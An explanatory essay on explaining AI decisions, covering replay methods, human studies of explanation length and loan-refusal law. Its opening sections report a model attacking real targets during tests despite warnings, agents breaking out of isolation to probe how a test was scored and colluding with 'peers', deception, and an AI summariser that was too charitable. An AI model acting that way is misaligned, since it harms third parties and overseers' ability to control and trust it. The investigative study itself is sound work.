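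The result of a replay also depends on where we make the edit. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next step, 55 per cent when one step came in between, and 40 per cent when three did. Without a reminder it never stopped. Its own recent activity seems to have kept it going. This is a problem for the method because a replay that starts halfway through an episode preserves that activity. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the misbehaviour in its replays may simply continue what came before.

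The UK government's AI Security Institute, AISI (2026), used replays to investigate a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project during a test in July. According to the Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, AISI gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. AISI repeatedly edited the summary to state that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, but the attack rate did not fall.

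This rules out the simplest excuse, that the model would have stopped if someone had told it the target was real. It doesn't show that the model believed what it was told. The model often still concluded in its reasoning that the target was simulated, yet when AISI asked, it would agree that an attack would be harmful and then go ahead. It also never made the opposite mistake of arguing that a simulated target was real. Simple confusion would probably have produced some mistakes of both kinds, and AISI calls the pattern motivated reasoning. This result doesn't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's finding that a plain statement stopped the model, because the two tests used different incidents and wording, and Anthropic put its statement in the latest output from the outside systems, not in a summary.

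We can also keep the episode the same and change the model. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic did this for AISI's incident. In replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time, while the rates for three other models were between 0 and 13 per cent. The situation alone therefore doesn't explain the attack. The 83 per cent rate applies only from that point on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions of any kind in nine of the 43 original runs, or 21 per cent.

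### Two motives that hide each other

Overdetermination, which we met with the loan, can also hide causes from a replay that changes only one thing. Suppose an agent opens a file that it has been told to leave alone. It had read that its score depended on finishing the task, and another agent had asked it for the file's contents. The file was in a folder called "Archive". We replay the episode 100 times for each combination of changes:

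| What we remove | Runs in which the agent opens the file |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 |
| The score | 90 |
| The request | 90 |
| The folder's name | 90 |
| The score and the request | 5 |
| The score and the folder's name | 90 |
| The request and the folder's name | 90 |
| All three | 5 |

The score and the request each give the agent a sufficient motive to open forbidden files. Single changes don't reveal this, because removing either one leaves the other in place. From those changes alone, we might conclude that the agent opens the files for no reason. When we combine changes, removing the request still makes no difference while the score is there, but it lowers the count by 85 once the score is gone. Changing the folder's name makes no difference, alone or in any combination.

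Testing every pair soon requires a large number of replays. Twenty circumstances form 190 pairs, which would take 19,000 replays at 100 each. Removing all the suspected circumstances and then putting each one back on its own often takes fewer. For twenty circumstances, this takes 21 sets of 100 replays. In the example, putting back either the score or the request raises the count from 5 to 90, and putting back the folder's name leaves it at 5. However, this method would miss two circumstances that have an effect only together, and an episode with so much removed may no longer resemble the original.

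Real counts also vary by chance. With 100 replays in each condition and a rate near 90 per cent, the margin of error for the difference between two conditions is about 8 percentage points, so a negative result doesn't rule out a small effect. As with the loan, the table doesn't show whether one of the motives was only a backup.

AISI's negative result could have a similar explanation. Mythos 5's belief that the target was simulated and its determination to finish the task may each have been enough to make it attack. If so, correcting the belief alone would not lower the attack rate. A replay that corrected the belief and also gave the model an acceptable way to finish or abandon the task would help test this explanation.

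### When nobody can run the model

Investigators can't always re-run a model to explain what it did. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) set out to explain why the agents acted as they did. METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI had deactivated after the incident, so the investigators couldn't question it or re-run it with something changed.

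The researchers worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They traced messages to the agents that had written and read them, so they could compare the information an agent had at a given moment with what it did next. To check for missing records, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They estimate that the agents in their collection produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages.

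The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, and METR concluded that they broke in mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. They already had a way to work out the answers, and many were confident that their own tasks were impossible to solve as intended. But they thought a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test made no such check and would have accepted the answers they already had. The explanation therefore has to cite what the agents believed about the scorer, because the way it actually worked gave them no reason to break in.

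METR gives two reasons why agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. The agents thought that the research into cheating would be broadly useful, and they were generally inclined to help their "peers". We can't tell from the transcripts whether either reason would have been enough alone. With access to the model, investigators could have replayed an agent's decision without the prospect of useful results, then without the requests from other agents, and then without both. METR also thinks that having an impossible task drove agents to look for ways to cheat, and the test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way. With the same access, investigators could have tested this explanation by giving the agents solvable tasks.

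The transcripts were also far too long for a few people to read in six days, so the investigators delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind most of the remaining 5 per cent of the agents. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR warns that it may therefore have described the agents' reasoning too charitably.

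METR has called for companies to log incidents like this and investigate the most serious ones. The Decoder reports that METR wants those investigations to establish what motives drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced those motives. The agreement with OpenAI left out the question about training.

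## How much to tell the person who asked

Investigators may need an account that runs to many pages, but a loan applicant usually gets a short letter. Researchers have studied how much such a short explanation should include by asking people which explanation they preferred, testing whether they understood the system, or looking at the decisions they made. An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

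### Which explanations people prefer

In *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, the psychologists Pacer and Lombrozo asked people to act as doctors on an alien planet and choose the most satisfying explanation for a patient's symptoms. In one version, the symptoms appear only when an alien has both Tritchet's disease and Morad's disease. Either the patient had developed the two independently, or Hummel's disease had caused both. The second explanation names three diseases instead of two but leaves only one unexplained, and 83 per cent of people chose it. In another version, Tritchet's disease alone causes the symptoms, and people chose between an explanation that names only that disease and one in which Hummel's disease had caused it. Both explanations leave one disease unexplained, and 44 per cent chose the longer one.

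People therefore seem to want few unexplained causes rather than few causes overall. In the first version, most people included Hummel's disease, even though it is redundant by the test of minimal sufficiency because the other two diseases guarantee the symptoms. But the experiment doesn't quite show that people like redundant detail. The shorter explanation stated that the patient did not have Hummel's disease, so people were choosing between rival accounts rather than between a long and a short version of the same one. The sample was also small, with 36 people left after comprehension checks.

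In a larger experiment, 291 people first saw how often each combination of diseases occurred among 120 aliens. These frequencies influenced their choices, but when the frequencies didn't favour the explanation with a single unexplained cause, people still chose it more often than was justified.

Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham’s Razor*, show how this preference can lead to mistakes. A museum's old clocks can run slow and skip hours. Misplaced spring-plugs cause both problems, worn gears cause only the slowness, and a winding malfunction causes only the skipping. Each fault occurs independently in 80 per cent of the clocks. People compared two explanations for a clock with both problems:

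- spring-plugs only: 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.2 per cent of clocks
- gears and winding only: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 12.8 per cent of clocks

The explanation with two faults is four times as likely, but people on average preferred the single fault, answering 1.13 on a scale from −5 to 5 where positive numbers favour it. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo think people overlook the faults an explanation describes as absent. In two further studies, the bias towards the single fault shrank when the absence of a fault affected what happened.

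The preference can also reverse. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults each compared an explanation that cited one cause with one that cited two. They modestly preferred the single cause when the alternative was two causes that produced the effect together. They preferred the explanation with two causes when either would have been enough alone, which is the case that matters most for the non-redundancy condition. This fits Harding and colleagues' argument that an explanation should sometimes name duplicate causes. But the preference for two causes sometimes reversed when people learned how common and reliable the causes were.

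Some of the preference for few causes may be a preference for easy reading. According to *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations*, the preference for few causes disappeared when the researchers described the more complex explanation more accessibly, without changing the number of causes. Zemla et al. (2023) found in five experiments that this preference also weakens when explanations describe how the causes work. An explanation with more causes can then include more of these details, which gives people a greater sense of understanding.

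### What helps people understand

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how much effort longer explanations take. People used a list of if-then rules to work out which foods or medicines would suit an alien, a subject chosen so that they couldn't rely on what they already knew. The researchers varied the number of rules from two to ten and, in a separate experiment, the number of specially defined concepts from one to five. They recruited 900 people but analysed only 367, mainly because many failed the practice questions.

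Each extra rule added about one second to the time people took to reach a correct answer, and each new concept added about six seconds. People also found longer explanations harder to use. But neither extra rules nor new concepts had a clear effect on accuracy. This may be because the researchers had told everyone to put accuracy before speed, so people took longer instead of making more mistakes. The practice questions had also screened out many of the people who would have struggled most.

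People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when a rule spelled out a combination of conditions than when it named the combination and defined the name elsewhere. A letter to an applicant should therefore probably say "a steady income and low debt" each time, instead of defining "sound finances" and referring back to it. Questions about whether changing one fact would change the result usually took the longest, and people got them wrong more often than questions that asked them to predict a result. A refused applicant wants to know whether such a change would alter the decision, so it is better to tell her than to give her the rule and let her work it out.

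People can probably use only a limited number of parts in an explanation. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and others of explanations that list the concepts behind a model's decision. The largest group of participants wanted fewer than 16 concepts, and accuracy was highest with a maximum of 8. The minimal sets of pixels and connections described earlier are far larger, so an explanation can be minimal and still be too long to read.

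A shorter explanation is worse if it leaves out something the reader needed. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, distinguish an explanation's soundness (whether what it states is true of the system) from its completeness (how much of the system it covers). They gave 17 people song recommendations from a program that combined 100 decision trees. The soundest explanations showed examples of the real trees, while the least sound described a single rule about one property of the song. The most complete explanations included an overview of the whole process, which the least complete left out. The researchers scored participants' understanding by counting their correct and incorrect statements about the program.

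| Explanation | Understanding | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Three of the four highest scores | Most people trusted it |
| Medium on both | Mostly among the lowest scores | Seemed less worth the effort |
| Sound but incomplete | Among the worst | Seemed less worth the effort |
| Complete but oversimplified | Second-best average | Seemed most worth the effort, but had the three lowest trust ratings |

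Kulesza and colleagues had expected the medium explanations to work best, because they thought the fullest ones would overwhelm people. Each group had four or five people, so the results are only suggestive. They also aren't evidence against removing redundant parts, such as a postcode that has no effect on a loan decision. The incomplete explanations in the study left out information about how the program worked, which people needed to answer the questions.

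Asking people whether they have understood an explanation is not a reliable way to find out. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of explanations of recommendations for groups, people rated their own understanding lower after trying six tasks that tested it than they had before.

### What helps people decide

The explanation people like best may have no effect on what they do. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) compared three explanation styles for a system that predicts how business processes will turn out. People were most satisfied with rule-based explanations and found them easiest to understand, but no style changed how confident they were in their decisions. Only explanations that listed the importance of each feature changed how much people agreed with the system. They made people in the low-accuracy group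 agree with it less, which may be an improvement if the system is often wrong.

An explanation can also help with a decision without improving understanding. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) cites an experiment on self-driving cars by Omeiza and others. People who learned why the car did one thing rather than another understood the car no better than people who got an ordinary "why" explanation, but they were better at working out who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

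Longer explanations can lead people to trust a system too much. Lage and colleagues cite a study of medical software by Bussone and others, in which overly detailed explanations increased trust but made people rely on the software too heavily. Short explanations, or none, prevented the overreliance but reduced trust. But short explanations can also create unearned trust. *Less or More* (2025), which tested language-model explanations on very small screens, warns that people may have trusted structured explanations because they were simple, not because people understood them.

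Giving the details in stages is one way to avoid choosing between a short explanation and a long one. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 32 people read about the data behind a property-recommendation tool and then critiqued the tool. Each person saw either a summary or a detailed account, either all at once or in steps. People were more comfortable with the summaries, but those who got the detailed account in steps wrote the best critiques, and found the task about as demanding as those who read a summary. Critiques from people who got the detailed account all at once weren't consistently better than those based on a summary. Each group had only about eight people, so the experiment needs repeating on a larger scale.

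How we describe an explanation's limits also matters. When there are too many minimal sets to list, we can report one and say that others exist. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) tested a similar disclosure with explanations that list how much each feature contributed to one output. People who learned what such an explanation didn't cover rated it as less detailed than people who saw the explanation alone. The ratings recovered when a conversational guide also supplied some of the missing information. These ratings don't show that people were worse off for knowing the limits, but they do give a company a reason not to disclose them unless someone requires it.

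### Turning the approval into a refusal

Suppose our applicant applies again a year later. She has lost her guarantor, her income is no longer steady and her debts are high, and the model refuses her. This decision has two minimal sufficient sets: having no guarantor and an unsteady income, and having no guarantor and high debt. Either set ensures a refusal, whatever the value of the third factor. Her income and her debt are now duplicate causes, and the missing guarantor is necessary.

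The bank could give her several true explanations, with different consequences if she acts on them:

| Reasons in the letter | Minimal sufficient set? | What she might do | Next result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantor, unsteady income | yes | Find a steady job | Refused because of her debts |
| No guarantor, high debt | yes | Pay off her debts | Refused because of her income |
| No guarantor | no, not sufficient | Find a guarantor | Approved |
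| All three | no, not minimal | Put all three right | Approved, after more work than necessary |

Both minimal sets can therefore lead her to fix something that won't get her the loan. The letter with only the necessary part gives her a quick solution but leaves out that improving her finances would also work, which she needs to know if she can't find a guarantor. The full list still doesn't show how the reasons combine.

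### What the law requires

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. A lender may not simply tell her that she failed to reach the required score. The official commentary doesn't fix the number of reasons, but it warns that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. This seems to favor short explanations, but it doesn't require a minimal set. The commentary also states that a lender using a scoring system must not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. A lender who reported her income but not her debts would find the omission hard to defend, since the two counted equally against her.

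One method the commentary accepts for choosing the reasons is to compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average score of people who only just passed. We can apply this to the points version of the loan rule, in which a guarantor earns two points, a steady income and low debt earn one each, and approval requires two. If applicants are spread evenly over the possible combinations, half of those with exactly two points have only a guarantor, and the other half have only a steady income and low debt.

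| Factor | Average among those who just passed | Our applicant | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Steady income | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Low debt | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Postcode | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The method keeps both duplicate causes and drops the irrelevant postcode. Its three reasons are also within the suggested limit of four. But the commentary doesn't require a lender to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so the bank could send her only the list. She still wouldn't know that a guarantor alone would be enough.

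The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, so a log of the model's computation would not be either.

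The Court didn't require a minimal set either. It suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Duplicate causes make this kind of contrastive explanation easy to get wrong. If the bank changes our applicant's fields one at a time, only adding a guarantor reverses the refusal. The bank might then tell her that her income and debts made no difference, even though changing both together would also reverse it. To follow the Court's suggestion properly, the bank would have to test combinations and report both of her contrastive sets: a guarantor, or a steady income with low debt.

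Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that rely on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, unless other EU law already provides the same right. Under the Act, it applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, until December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. The proposal didn't change the date for Article 86, but the right depends on those rules and may be hard to use before they apply.

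"Main elements" is a lower standard than a full mechanistic account, and the article doesn't require the elements to be non-redundant or mention duplicate causes. The most natural reading is that the bank should mention both her income and her debts, because neither is more of a main element than the other.

A letter that should satisfy all three rules could be short:

> We refused your application because you have no guarantor, your income is unsteady and your debts are high. We would have approved it with a guarantor, or with both a steady income and low debts. A steady income or low debts alone would not have been enough.

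The bank might have to change the opening sentence if it used a different program. Suppose the program stops checking her finances as soon as it finds an unsteady income, then looks for a guarantor. It never checks her debts, and Regulation B's commentary requires the reasons to describe factors the lender actually considered. So the bank should remove the debts from the reasons for the refusal, but keep them in the sentence about what would have led to approval, because she still needs to know about them before she applies again.

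The last sentence of the letter follows logically from the one before it, so a strict non-redundancy condition would require deleting it. Lage and colleagues' results are a reason to keep it, because people were slow and less accurate when they had to work out whether a change would affect the result. Their experiments didn't test letters like this one, but the extra sentence takes a few seconds to read and could save her from a second refusal.
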